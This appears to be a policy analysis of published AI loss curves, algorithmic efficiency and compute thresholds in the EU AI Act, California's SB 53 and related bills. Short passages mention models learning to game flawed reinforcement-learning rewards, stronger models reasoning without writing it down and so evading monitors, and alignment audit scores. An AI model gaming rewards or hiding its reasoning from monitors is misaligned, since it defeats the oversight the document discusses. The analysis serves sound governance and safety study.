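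One explanation for the sudden improvement is that delayed work all arrived at once. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. Many people also believed that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. In this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary research, and then used the computing capacity it had built up for a few progressively larger runs. The timing fits, since five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, and outside estimates put a company's largest runs at three to four months. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this account but thinks any alternative has to improve on it, and faults METR's analysis for omitting it.

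The account is plausible, and if it is right, the recent rate is a poor guide to future progress. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, loss fell from 0.91 to 0.761, an average of 0.041 a year. If OpenAI was catching up on delayed work, that average is probably a better estimate of its underlying progress than either 0.022 or 0.156. Better methods and more compute would also have arrived in the same few models, which would make their effects hardest to separate.

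Another possible explanation is that AI systems now speed up the research itself. The delayed-work account doesn't rule this out, but a single steep stretch of less than a year, after a long plateau, is weak evidence of such a speedup.

### Doubts about the measurements

Part of the plateau may come from a change of tokenizer. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer, GPT-4o switched to o200k, and there is some concern that OpenAI's figures don't correct for the switch. If the new tokenizer cuts the test code into 10% fewer tokens, loss per token rises by 11% for the same total error. GPT-4o's score of 0.904 would then correspond to 0.81 on the old tokenizer, well below GPT-4's 0.91. In that case, OpenAI's pretraining improved a good deal in 2024 and the later acceleration is less dramatic. But the switch can't explain the decline in 2026 unless OpenAI changed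 tokenizers again.

A fair comparison would divide the total loss by a quantity that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, such as the number of bytes in the text. Ivanov normalized the losses of open-weight models to remove the tokenizer's effect.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI trends, has suggested that the shape of the graph is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI acknowledges the held-out dataset is small. All the models are tested on the same text, so random variation in its difficulty mostly cancels out in comparisons and is unlikely to produce a drop of 0.15. But differences of a few thousandths, such as the one between GPT-4o and o3, could easily be noise.

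Ord has also objected that the test consists of code, and that developers have put more code in their recent training data. This would make newer models look better than they are in general, as in the last row of the earlier table. Ivanov tested open-weight models on code, web text and miscellaneous data, all newer than the models' training data. Losses on the three mixtures correlated strongly, and the choice of mixture made little difference to his main result. But the correlations between individual datasets were sometimes weaker, and OpenAI's test uses only one dataset, its own codebase.

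### Anthropic's loss curve and compute

Anthropic published its loss curve on December 4, in Kaplan's reply to Pachocki. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, lists many of the values. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 0.279 in February 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview had 0.250 in April 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, had 0.237, and an unreleased model from November had 0.225.

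Anthropic's loss values are about a third of OpenAI's, but this doesn't show whose models are better, because the two companies used different test texts. Davidmanheim (2026) adds that Anthropic's tokenizer produces more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

By the values above, Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.025 from then until Mythos Preview, and 0.043 from Mythos Preview to the November model. The last rate is about 2.4 times the first, a much smaller acceleration than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR also finds the change less clear at Anthropic, partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was relatively flat.

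This modest acceleration depends partly on the unreleased November model. Loss fell by 0.025 from Mythos Preview to the November model, and almost half of that fall came after Fable 5.2. METR left OpenAI's internal model out of its fit, and leaving out Anthropic's would make the acceleration even smaller.

Anthropic published no compute figures for individual models, but it did reveal something about their size. Sam McCandlish, its chief architect, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, and in many cases far less. Outside estimates had generally been too high. ($10^{26}$ FLOP is also the threshold in AI laws in California and New York.)

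Errors in those estimates would bias the fits in earlier sections. If a dataset lists a Claude model at $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and the true figure is $10^{26}$, the fit understates that model's efficiency threefold. If the overestimates apply mainly to recent models, the fit also understates the rate of algorithmic progress.

Kaplan goes further, concluding that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, has an ECI of 162.5. DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, has an ECI of 139.7 and used $4.0 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP of training compute, including post-training. If Fable 5 is one of the models below $10^{26}$ FLOP, it used at most 25 times as much compute as R1, which should add at most 12 points at 8.5 points per tenfold increase. The actual difference is 23 points, so better methods account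 for at least about half of it. Starting from DeepSeek-V3 instead raises this minimum to almost 60%.

These shares are lower bounds because the true compute could be far less than $10^{26}$ FLOP. If it were $3 \times 10^{25}$, methods would account for two thirds of the gain over R1. However, "better methods" here includes longer answers and more practice on tasks like those in the benchmarks. The check also compares different developers and relies on a compute slope from three older model families. Kaplan's claim is therefore credible for this period, but establishing how much methods dominate would require the actual compute figures.

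Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. But he thinks that as research becomes more productive, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding $10^{26}$ FLOP in a single training run.

### Equal loss, different capability

Kaplan objects to loss as a measure of capability mainly because it misses the gains from reinforcement learning. His evidence comes from both companies' models. The table uses each company's published loss values and Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, as 机器之心 reports them.

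| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's version of the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

From GPT-4o to o3, loss barely changed while the index rose by 22 points. This index seems to have roughly the same scale as Epoch's, because the two give similar scores for GPT-4o and o1. If so, those 22 points are equivalent to almost 400 times more compute. An effective-compute calculation based on loss would put the increase close to zero. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less on the index.

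Ivanov measured the same effect across 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. His time-indexed fit predicted ECI scores from release date and base-model loss instead of compute. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). At 8.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, that is equivalent to multiplying compute by 6.5 each year, a gain that loss doesn't capture. Some of it may come from distillation or longer answers.

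Since 2026, the discrepancy has reversed. OpenAI's loss has fallen much faster, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index (MCI) shows a matching acceleration. METR expected some change, because loss is probably related to at least some aspects of intelligence.

In a research note dated December 5, described by Techkoll, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich suggest that models differ in how well they predict text and how effectively they use additional output tokens. Benchmark scores depend on both. Models can write long answers on the ECI and the MCI, so a model that makes better use of them can score higher even if its base model is no better. The balance between the two abilities has changed over time in OpenAI's models. OpenAI's overall progress may have continued at a similar rate throughout, coming mostly from better use of tokens during the plateau in loss and more from pretraining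 in 2026.

METR offers this only as a possible explanation, in a format that gets less review than its reports. If this explanation is right, tests that allow only short answers with no written reasoning should show that scores were fairly flat during the plateau and accelerated in 2026. There is already some support for this, as OpenAI reports that models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning as loss falls.

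nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread still active in late 2026, observes that OpenAI's ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Many people attribute the later speedup to coding agents that help with AI research. nostalgebraist suggests that it could instead be the same gain from large-scale reasoning training, reaching Anthropic later. OpenAI's speedup, at least, came during the plateau in loss, so pretraining can't have caused it.

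### Limits based on loss

Pachocki published OpenAI's losses to support his proposal that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they have reached specific milestones in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Loss is useful for this purpose because it summarizes broad ability in one number, doesn't saturate the way benchmarks do, and is available before reinforcement learning begins. It may also give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test.

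Unlike a compute limit, a loss limit also accounts for better pretraining methods. Two models with the same loss count as equal even if one used ten times as much compute.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's unreleased model from November is at 0.732. At METR's recent rate of 0.156 a year, OpenAI would reach that range in about two and a half to four months. At the earlier rate of 0.022, it would take one and a half to two and a half years. So how soon a limit at that level would start to constrain development depends mostly on whether the 2026 rate continues.

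A limit on loss alone could go wrong. In the table above, a limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Ivanov calculates that if his result holds for the leading companies, capping loss would slow progress by half at most. He adds that this doesn't make it a bad policy, since slowing it by half might be better than nothing or even about right.

Kaplan also thinks developers could raise their reported loss too easily. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add other training objectives, or let the format of their training data drift from that of the test text. These changes need not weaken the final model much after reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a company loses almost nothing by making it worse. To make a capability index look worse, a company would have to make its product worse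 or report false results, which an auditor has a better chance of catching.

Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could be arbitrarily capable. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be trivially easy, but thinks loss is still harder to manipulate than most alternatives. He also thinks that any limit covering only pretraining is insufficient.

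Kaplan's last objection concerns safety. If a rule limits only pretraining, companies will probably do more reinforcement learning on smaller base models, and could even move ordinary text prediction into that later stage. He thinks this is riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a mistake in the rewards of just one can teach a model to pursue high scores in unintended ways.

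Kaplan supports this with automated alignment audits of four recent models that went through similar post-training. Models with stronger pretraining behaved better. The scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, were 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He calls the evidence preliminary because the sample has only four models and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested.

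OpenAI is concerned that stronger base models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which would make them harder to monitor. Kaplan agrees that this is a risk but replies that the models used as monitors will improve too. He still considers it more dangerous to restrict pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted. Both risks are poorly measured, and a comparison of four models can't settle which is greater.

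Pachocki's proposal refers to "other measurements" besides perplexity, so these objections apply mainly to a limit based on loss alone. Anthropic's alternative keeps loss as an early warning and adds capability indices, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators would also test unreleased models, and companies would wait some days before using a new model for their own capabilities research.

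### What compute figures would add

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without compute figures, readers can't tell how much of the improvement in the published losses came from larger training runs and how much from better methods, or even convert those losses reliably into effective compute.

Converting the drop in loss from o3's 0.902 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 into effective compute requires a floor and an exponent for some reference recipe on OpenAI's test code. With a floor of 0.5 and an exponent of 0.1, the drop is equivalent to 75 times more compute. Lowering the floor to 0.3 reduces this to 14 times, while keeping the floor at 0.5 and halving the exponent to 0.05 raises it to about 5,600 times.

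If the 75-fold figure is right, OpenAI could have used 25 times more compute with methods three times as efficient, or three times more compute with methods 25 times as efficient. The loss curve would be the same in both cases, but progress in 2026 would come mostly from chips in the first and mostly from research in the second.

If OpenAI published the compute of all 13 models, readers could use the 75-fold figure to identify the right combination for this pair. But a curve fitted to loss and compute across the 13 models would still be a pooled fit, with the same bias as other pooled fits. OpenAI would also need to publish results for one recipe at several sizes to supply the missing floor and exponent.

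It would help a great deal if OpenAI trained one more model, using GPT-6.2's recipe but only as much pretraining compute as o3's base model used. Under the same assumptions, a loss of about 0.86 would indicate a threefold gain from better methods, and a loss of about 0.79 would indicate a 25-fold gain.

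## What the confounding means for a fixed FLOP threshold

A pooled fit predicts the same capability for a given amount of training compute regardless of date, so a legislature that relies on one can set a FLOP threshold at the wrong level even when the fit forecasts well.

In the worked example, ten times the compute adds 10 points. Suppose that today's frontier models use $10^{25}$ FLOP and score 50, and that a legislature wants extra duties to apply once models score 68. The frontier-only line, with its slope of 18, puts that score at $10^{26}$ FLOP, so the legislature sets its threshold there. If compute keeps growing fourfold a year and methods keep improving threefold, the frontier reaches 68 points and $10^{26}$ FLOP together after 1.7 years, and the threshold looks right. But if compute growth slows to twofold a year, the frontier reaches 68 points after 2.3 years with only $5 \times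 10^{25}$ FLOP, half the threshold, and the law wouldn't cover those models.

### Current thresholds and who can change them

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if it was trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The article requires the European Commission to amend this threshold when technical developments, such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware, make that necessary. A model can also be classified as having systemic risk if evaluations show high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that it qualifies, as Caputo (2025) describes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*.

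California's SB 53 applies to foundation models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting those the developer later uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, with some provisions following a year later, according to the National Law Review. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above \$500 million.

California lawmakers have twice considered letting officials change the definition, but neither proposal became law. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year by regulation. According to a California Assembly analysis, an early version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer as technology advanced. A later Assembly analysis lists the removal of that power among several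 changes meant to reduce opposition. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will review the definitions every year and recommend whether to update them, with the first review due by January 1, 2027. Only the legislature can act on the recommendations.

New York's RAISE Act also uses $10^{26}$, and Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). President Biden's October 2023 executive order required reports on models above $10^{26}$ operations and on data centres able to perform more than $10^{20}$ operations a second. Caputo notes that both figures were meant to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce defined better ones. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

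On December 7, 2026, California Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would strengthen SB 53 and lower its threshold to $10^{25}$ FLOP (Mowshowitz, 2026, *RTFB*).

### How quickly a capability slips below the line

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of $r$ each year, a capability that took $C_0$ in year 0 takes

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{r^t}$$

after $t$ years. The table starts from $10^{26}$ FLOP and uses three of the published rates: threefold from pretraining loss, sixfold from capability scores at the frontier, and the 16-fold median for catch-up progress. The last column gives the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the training in 90 days, at the speed implied by the Commission's H100 example.

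| Yearly fall in required compute | Compute needed after three years (FLOP) | H100 chips for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10^{26}$ | 26,000 |
| Threefold | $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ | 970 |
| Sixfold | $4.6 \times 10^{23}$ | 120 |
| 16-fold | $2.4 \times 10^{22}$ | 6 |

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that first required compute equal to California's threshold will require less than the EU's after 2.1 years. This takes 1.3 years at sixfold a year and ten months at 16-fold. Even at the slowest of these rates, a model trained with twice the threshold compute could be matched after about eight months by one trained with less than the threshold.

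Catch-up progress is the right kind of rate for this question, because the table follows a capability that somebody has already reached. But the estimate of 16-fold a year comes from models released over about two years, and extending it to three years implies a 4,096-fold gain. By comparison, the 2024 fit by Ho and colleagues gives a 22,000-fold gain over nine years. So the bottom row is better read as a pessimistic case than as a forecast.

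MIRI's higher catch-up figure, about 60-fold a year, should not be compounded. Three years at that rate would reduce $10^{26}$ FLOP to $4.6 \times 10^{20}$, which one H100 could perform in 11 days and which is less than DeepMind used to train a Gopher model with 417 million parameters.

The main problem is that much of a fast catch-up comes from savings that can't be repeated. The first model to reach a capability level often used far more compute than it needed, and followers can remove that waste only once. They can also learn from the leader's outputs, or add reasoning training to a model that had none, but doing so again the next year won't save as much. Suppose a 60-fold fall in required compute in the first year combines a threefold improvement in methods, which recurs each year, with a 20-fold gain from these one-off sources. After three years the total is $27 \times 20 = 540$, and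 matching the original model takes $1.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, about 400 times more than if the 60-fold fall had repeated every year. The 60-fold figure also depends heavily on a single capability level.

### Wider access and stronger models at the line

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of better methods, both of which have consequences for a threshold. More developers can afford a given capability (the access effect), and each developer gets more capability from the compute it already has (the performance effect).

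The table above describes the access effect. The performance effect is the yearly rise in the score of a model trained with a fixed amount of compute, here exactly $10^{26}$ FLOP. If ten times the compute adds 8.5 ECI points, as in the LLaMA families, a threefold yearly improvement in methods raises the score by 4 points a year, or 12 over three years. A sixfold yearly improvement raises it by 20 points over three years, which is the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

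These problems call for different responses. When a capability no longer requires compute above the threshold, the law stops covering developers who can produce it with less, and lowering the threshold addresses this. Lowering the threshold doesn't help when models trained at the threshold become more capable. The law still covers models above the threshold, but its duties may have become too weak for them. For example, a requirement to publish a safety plan might suit the models of year 0 but be inadequate three years later.

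Pilz and colleagues also conclude, more reassuringly, that large developers tend to reach new capabilities first because they benefit from better methods too, which gives governments time to prepare defences before others catch up. In the worked example, a developer with a tenth of the frontier's compute trails it by 10 points, or about 11 months, and one with a hundredth trails it by almost two years. These lags assume that all developers have equally good methods. A small developer with better methods than the leaders would have a shorter lag, and the estimates by Mertens and colleagues suggest that methods differ enough between developers to affect these lags.

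### Capable models below the thresholds

A model trained with less compute than the EU's threshold has already outperformed one above it. Caputo counts GPT-4 among the models that qualify under the Act, so its training compute was above $10^{25}$ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months later, used about $3.4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and scored 6.9 points higher than GPT-4 on the ECI. At 8.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, that lead is equivalent to a further 6.5-fold increase in compute. The total efficiency gain is therefore at least 19-fold, or 5.4-fold a year.

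That is close to the sixfold estimate, but the comparison covers only two models from different developers, and V3's developers could learn from what others had done. The Commission could still classify such a model as high-impact on other grounds, but it would have to notice the model first, because the presumption no longer covers it.

California's threshold misses even models at the frontier of capability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 are below $10^{26}$ FLOP, including reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). SB 53 also counts those stages, so models below the threshold are not legally frontier models, regardless of their capabilities.

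SB 53 would still cover Anthropic if it has trained even one model above the threshold, since some of the duties apply to the company. Anthropic also tests its models under its own policy, so the gap is mainly in what the state can require for a particular model. But if a developer stayed at the frontier without a single run above $10^{26}$ FLOP, as Kaplan thinks possible, SB 53 would not apply to it at all.

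For developers far below the threshold, a single yearly multiplier probably overstates the change. Suppose that three years of new methods give a 27-fold gain at $10^{26}$ FLOP, and that the gain shrinks at lower compute as steeply as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, by a factor of 2.4 for each tenfold reduction. The compute needed to match the original model then satisfies

$$C \times 27 \left(\frac{C}{10^{26}}\right)^{0.39} = 10^{26},$$

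which gives $9.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP instead of $3.7 \times 10^{24}$. A developer with only $10^{23}$ FLOP would get a 1.8-fold gain from the same methods.

This gives a regulator only limited reassurance. The LSTM comparison is an extreme case, and some improvements, such as distillation and perhaps careful data selection, favour small runs. A small developer that can train on a frontier model's outputs could do considerably better than this calculation suggests.

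### Agreements that depend on monitoring compute

Several proposals for slowing AI development rely on governments finding every cluster of chips large enough for a dangerous training run. Anthropic's figures started a dispute about whether such proposals can work. backslashN calls the figures "really bad news" for most of them and gives the example of a proposed framework called Plan A. Its designers thought it safe to publish advances in methods because every cluster big enough to exploit them would be monitored. If frontier models need less compute than people believed, smaller, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous soon, or may be already.

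Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling, replied that Anthropic's statement covers most of its 2026 models, so the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more compute. The relevant figure is the compute at which the more dangerous capabilities appear. If Claude Fable 5 took $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, and methods found since then reduce the compute needed by about a factor of three, matching it would still take $10^{26}$ FLOP. Another commenter thought the news meant covert projects would be easier than Plan A's designers had assumed, so a pause couldn't last as long.

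Nesov's figures are guesses, but the framing is useful because it makes the dispute about how long the agreement would be sufficient. Suppose inspectors reliably find any cluster of more than 1,000 H100s. A hidden cluster just below that size could perform $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP in 90 days. The agreement stops being sufficient when the compute needed for a dangerous model falls to that level.

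| Compute needed at the start (FLOP) | Time left at threefold a year | Time left at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $3 \times 10^{26}$ | 4.0 years | 2.4 years |
| $10^{26}$ | 3.0 years | 1.8 years |

If a frontier model turns out to have taken a third as much compute as expected, the agreement therefore loses a year at the slower rate and seven months at the faster one. That is a serious loss but doesn't make monitoring pointless. A hidden cluster that runs for a year instead of 90 days causes a slightly larger loss, about 15 months at the slower rate. And if outsiders overestimated the compute of recent models, they probably also underestimated how fast methods were improving, which would move an agreement from the middle column toward the right-hand one.

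Inspectors would also have to look well beyond the best-known companies. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest belongs to large firms with no plans for a frontier model, but it could be used to train one.

### Would a compute limit slow the methods too?

These times assume that methods keep improving while the agreement is in force. Researchers need compute for experiments, so a strict enough limit might also slow that improvement. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how strict the limit would have to be.

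Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 pretraining innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he added up the compute for all the experiments reported in the original paper and noted the speed of the hardware. The experiments behind the Transformer took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, which one H100 could do in a day. Nine of the 36 took almost no compute, because they are faster ways of doing the same mathematics and their inventors didn't need to train whole models to check them.

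Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under compute caps. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, or a limit of eight H100s per developer, would still have allowed about half. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He draws the same conclusion about US export controls on chips, since rival countries already have enough hardware for this kind of research.

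A threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP for a single training run is far looser than these caps, so it would hardly restrict experiments at all.

Strict caps may slow progress more than the headline figure implies, because the count covers only published experiments. It leaves out failed attempts and much of the later work of checking that an idea still helps in large models. But researchers with less compute would plan their experiments more carefully and favour ideas that take little compute to test. The count also treats every innovation as equal, so half of the innovations could account for much more or much less than half of the efficiency gain.

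Experiments are also getting bigger. Among innovations that used more than negligible compute, total compute per innovation grew 2.5-fold a year. If this continues to 2028, the median innovation will take $10^{24}$ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and caps at those levels might begin to slow research. Such caps would still be 10 to 100 times below what frontier models used for training in 2025. Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which experimental compute drives progress in methods, also implies that these caps would matter, though neither study shows that they would stop progress.

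### Lowering the figure

To keep a threshold at a fixed level of capability, a legislature would have to divide it by $r$ every year. If $r = 3$, a threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP becomes $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ after one year, $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ after two and $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ after three. The best argument for doing this is that a given model doesn't become less risky just because training it takes less compute. If anything, the risk rises because more people can train it.

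AB 1 was introduced about 14 months after SB 53 was signed in September 2025. Over that time, the required compute would have fallen 3.7-fold at the threefold rate, 8.4-fold at the sixfold rate and 27-fold at the 16-fold rate. AB 1's tenfold cut in the threshold, to $10^{25}$ FLOP, more than offsets the fall at the first two rates but falls short at the third.

A lower threshold covers more developers, most of them far from the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed $10^{25}$ FLOP by the end of 2028, compared with 45 to 148 above $10^{26}$. Both counts grow faster each year. The forecast predates Anthropic's disclosure, so it may be somewhat high, but the difference between the thresholds is large either way.

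The disagreement among published rates is an even bigger obstacle. If a law lowers its threshold threefold a year but the true rate is sixfold, the threshold will be eight times too high after three years. If the law assumes sixfold and the true rate is threefold, the threshold will be eight times too low, and a regulator may spend time on models that pose little danger.

### Raising it

Some lawmakers have a different purpose, which favors raising the threshold. They want to regulate whichever models are at the frontier, because those models' abilities are the least understood. As compute gets cheaper and training runs grow, a fixed threshold captures more and more ordinary models. Barnett cites an estimate that training compute per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP that costs \$100 million would cost about \$46 million three years later, which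 companies the law was not meant to burden could afford.

A threshold could also follow the frontier automatically. Kumar and Manning consider one that covers every model trained with compute within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. This threshold would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which a regulator could plan for.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, also prefers a moving threshold, such as a percentile of the compute used by each year's models, to a fixed one. But Hooker mainly argues that compute is an unreliable guide to risk. Falcon 180B, a large open model from 2023, performs worse than Llama 3 8B from 2024, which was trained with about a fifth as much compute.

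That objection applies to moving thresholds too. If one company trains a model with $2 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP and mediocre methods, a threshold at a tenth of the largest run rises to $2 \times 10^{26}$ and excludes more efficient rivals trained with less compute than that. Such a rule would not cover the 2026 Claude models, even though some of them advanced the frontier. Raising the threshold also leaves out capabilities that have already spread to smaller developers. The hundredth model that can help with biological weapons, for example, isn't obviously less of a concern than the first.

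### Reviewing it periodically

Reviews let officials respond to evidence instead of committing to a rate years in advance. They could raise the threshold for one reason and lower it for another, or decide that the two cancel out.

How well this works depends on who can change the threshold. The Commission can amend the EU's threshold without a new law, while California's reviewers can only recommend changes. With annual reviews, the threshold can be off by a factor of three to six before anyone reconsiders it, and waiting for legislation adds to the error. AB 1 suggests that lawmakers can act fairly quickly when alarmed, but it was still only a bill in December 2026.

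Reviewers would also need better data than the public has, because they could use published studies to defend almost any change between twofold and 20-fold a year.

Epoch AI's article with Google DeepMind points out that developers now spend compute on reasoning training, teacher models and synthetic data as well as pretraining, and that nobody knows well how much each of these adds to capability. Updating the threshold from time to time therefore isn't enough, as it would be if only pretraining had improved, because a new number wouldn't settle which operations should count. The EU, for example, counts the generation of synthetic data toward training compute, while the 2023 US order did not.

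### Counting effective compute

In principle, a threshold set in effective compute would not drift as algorithms improve, because a developer that found a training recipe ten times as efficient would reach the threshold with a tenth of the physical compute.

There are two ways to put this into law. A regulator could publish one multiplier for each year and apply it to everybody. This is equivalent to lowering the threshold on a schedule, because

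$$C \times r^t > T \quad \text{exactly when} \quad C > \frac{T}{r^t}.$$

It adds complexity without adding information, and it gives good and bad methods the same credit.

The alternative is to measure each model's own compute-equivalent gain. A regulator would have to choose a reference recipe and a test text, keep both fixed, and get someone to train the reference at several sizes. The choice of recipe and text can change the result several-fold. The regulator would also need confidential details from developers who have an interest in a low result. And a gain calculated from pretraining loss would leave out the effect of reasoning training. Measured gains are therefore a weak legal trigger, though they are good evidence for a review.

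### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler knew of these weaknesses when they made the original case for compute thresholds. Their 2024 paper *Training Compute Thresholds*, which is separate from the Joint Research Centre study of the same name, argues that compute is the most suitable available measure for identifying models that deserve a closer look, because it can be known before training begins, outsiders can verify it, and it correlates with capability. However, they call it an imperfect proxy for risk and expect efficiency gains to weaken the link between any particular threshold and the risk at that level. They therefore want compute to trigger notification and testing, and the test results to determine which safety measures a developer must take.

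This kind of filter can tolerate drift better than a rule that imposes heavy duties directly. If crossing the threshold only triggers a notification and a round of tests, a regulator can set it low and accept many false alarms. Suppose the regulator wants to keep catching models as capable as a year-0 model trained with $10^{26}$ FLOP for three years. It could start the threshold at $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP if it expects algorithmic efficiency to triple each year, or at $4.6 \times 10^{23}$ to be safe against a sixfold yearly gain. More recent work by Epoch AI still supports this use. Epoch AI expects new capabilities to keep appearing among the models with the most compute, so a regulator can use compute to choose which models to test, even if compute can't predict what the tests will find.

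The filter still has to be low enough to catch the models that need testing, since nobody tests a model that never triggers it. Caputo expects the EU's threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because the authorities have limited staff and need some cut-off to decide which models to evaluate. Choosing them is easy while a few well-known companies produce all the leading models, but it becomes much harder if many developers can reach the same level of capability in different ways.

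Capability tests have a measurement problem too, because their results depend on the token budget, as the UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* also warns. A rule based on test scores would therefore need to fix a budget, and one that is too small would let dangerous models pass. Test scores also arrive later than compute figures. A compute figure is available before the developer has spent the money, but a capability score requires a model to test, and by then somebody could already have stolen the model or used it internally.

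### Rules based on the developer

SB 53 already combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold, and policymakers could give more weight to criteria based on the developer. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), identifies which companies the law should cover as one of the main design choices still open to California. A company's total research spending is harder to shrink than any single training run. OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, while its research budget almost doubled. A rule based on the company would have continued to apply without amendment.

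Dean and Larsen (2026) go further in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They want companies to log and classify all their computing work and publish, about every two weeks, how much compute went to improving capabilities and how much to serving customers, safety and other uses. An outside auditor would check the figures. To slow down, a company would shift compute from capabilities research to other work. In their example, the share for capabilities falls from 66% to 20%. Mowshowitz reports that SB 27, a second California bill from December 7, would impose limits of this kind and require a delay before companies can use new models for AI research.

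Unlike a threshold on individual runs, such limits apply to experiments as well as final training runs, so they restrict the research that produces better methods. A company can't escape them by training a smaller model more efficiently.

The weak point is classifying research as safety or capabilities. Much safety research also improves capabilities, and Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition to separate the two. They don't consider their basic method robust enough for companies with a strong incentive to cheat, but think that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. Limiting a company's share of compute also doesn't cap the amount of compute. If the company doubles its total compute, a 20% share allows twice as many experiments.

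Small developers are the other difficulty. In SB 53, the California Legislature (2025) acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need new legislation. The recommendations announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) would partly address this with baseline standards for all AI companies. How well those standards work would depend on the state's ability to find out who is training what. If algorithmic progress is sixfold a year, about 120 H100s are enough after three years to reproduce a capability that once took 26,000, and the owner of 120 chips may have no revenue.
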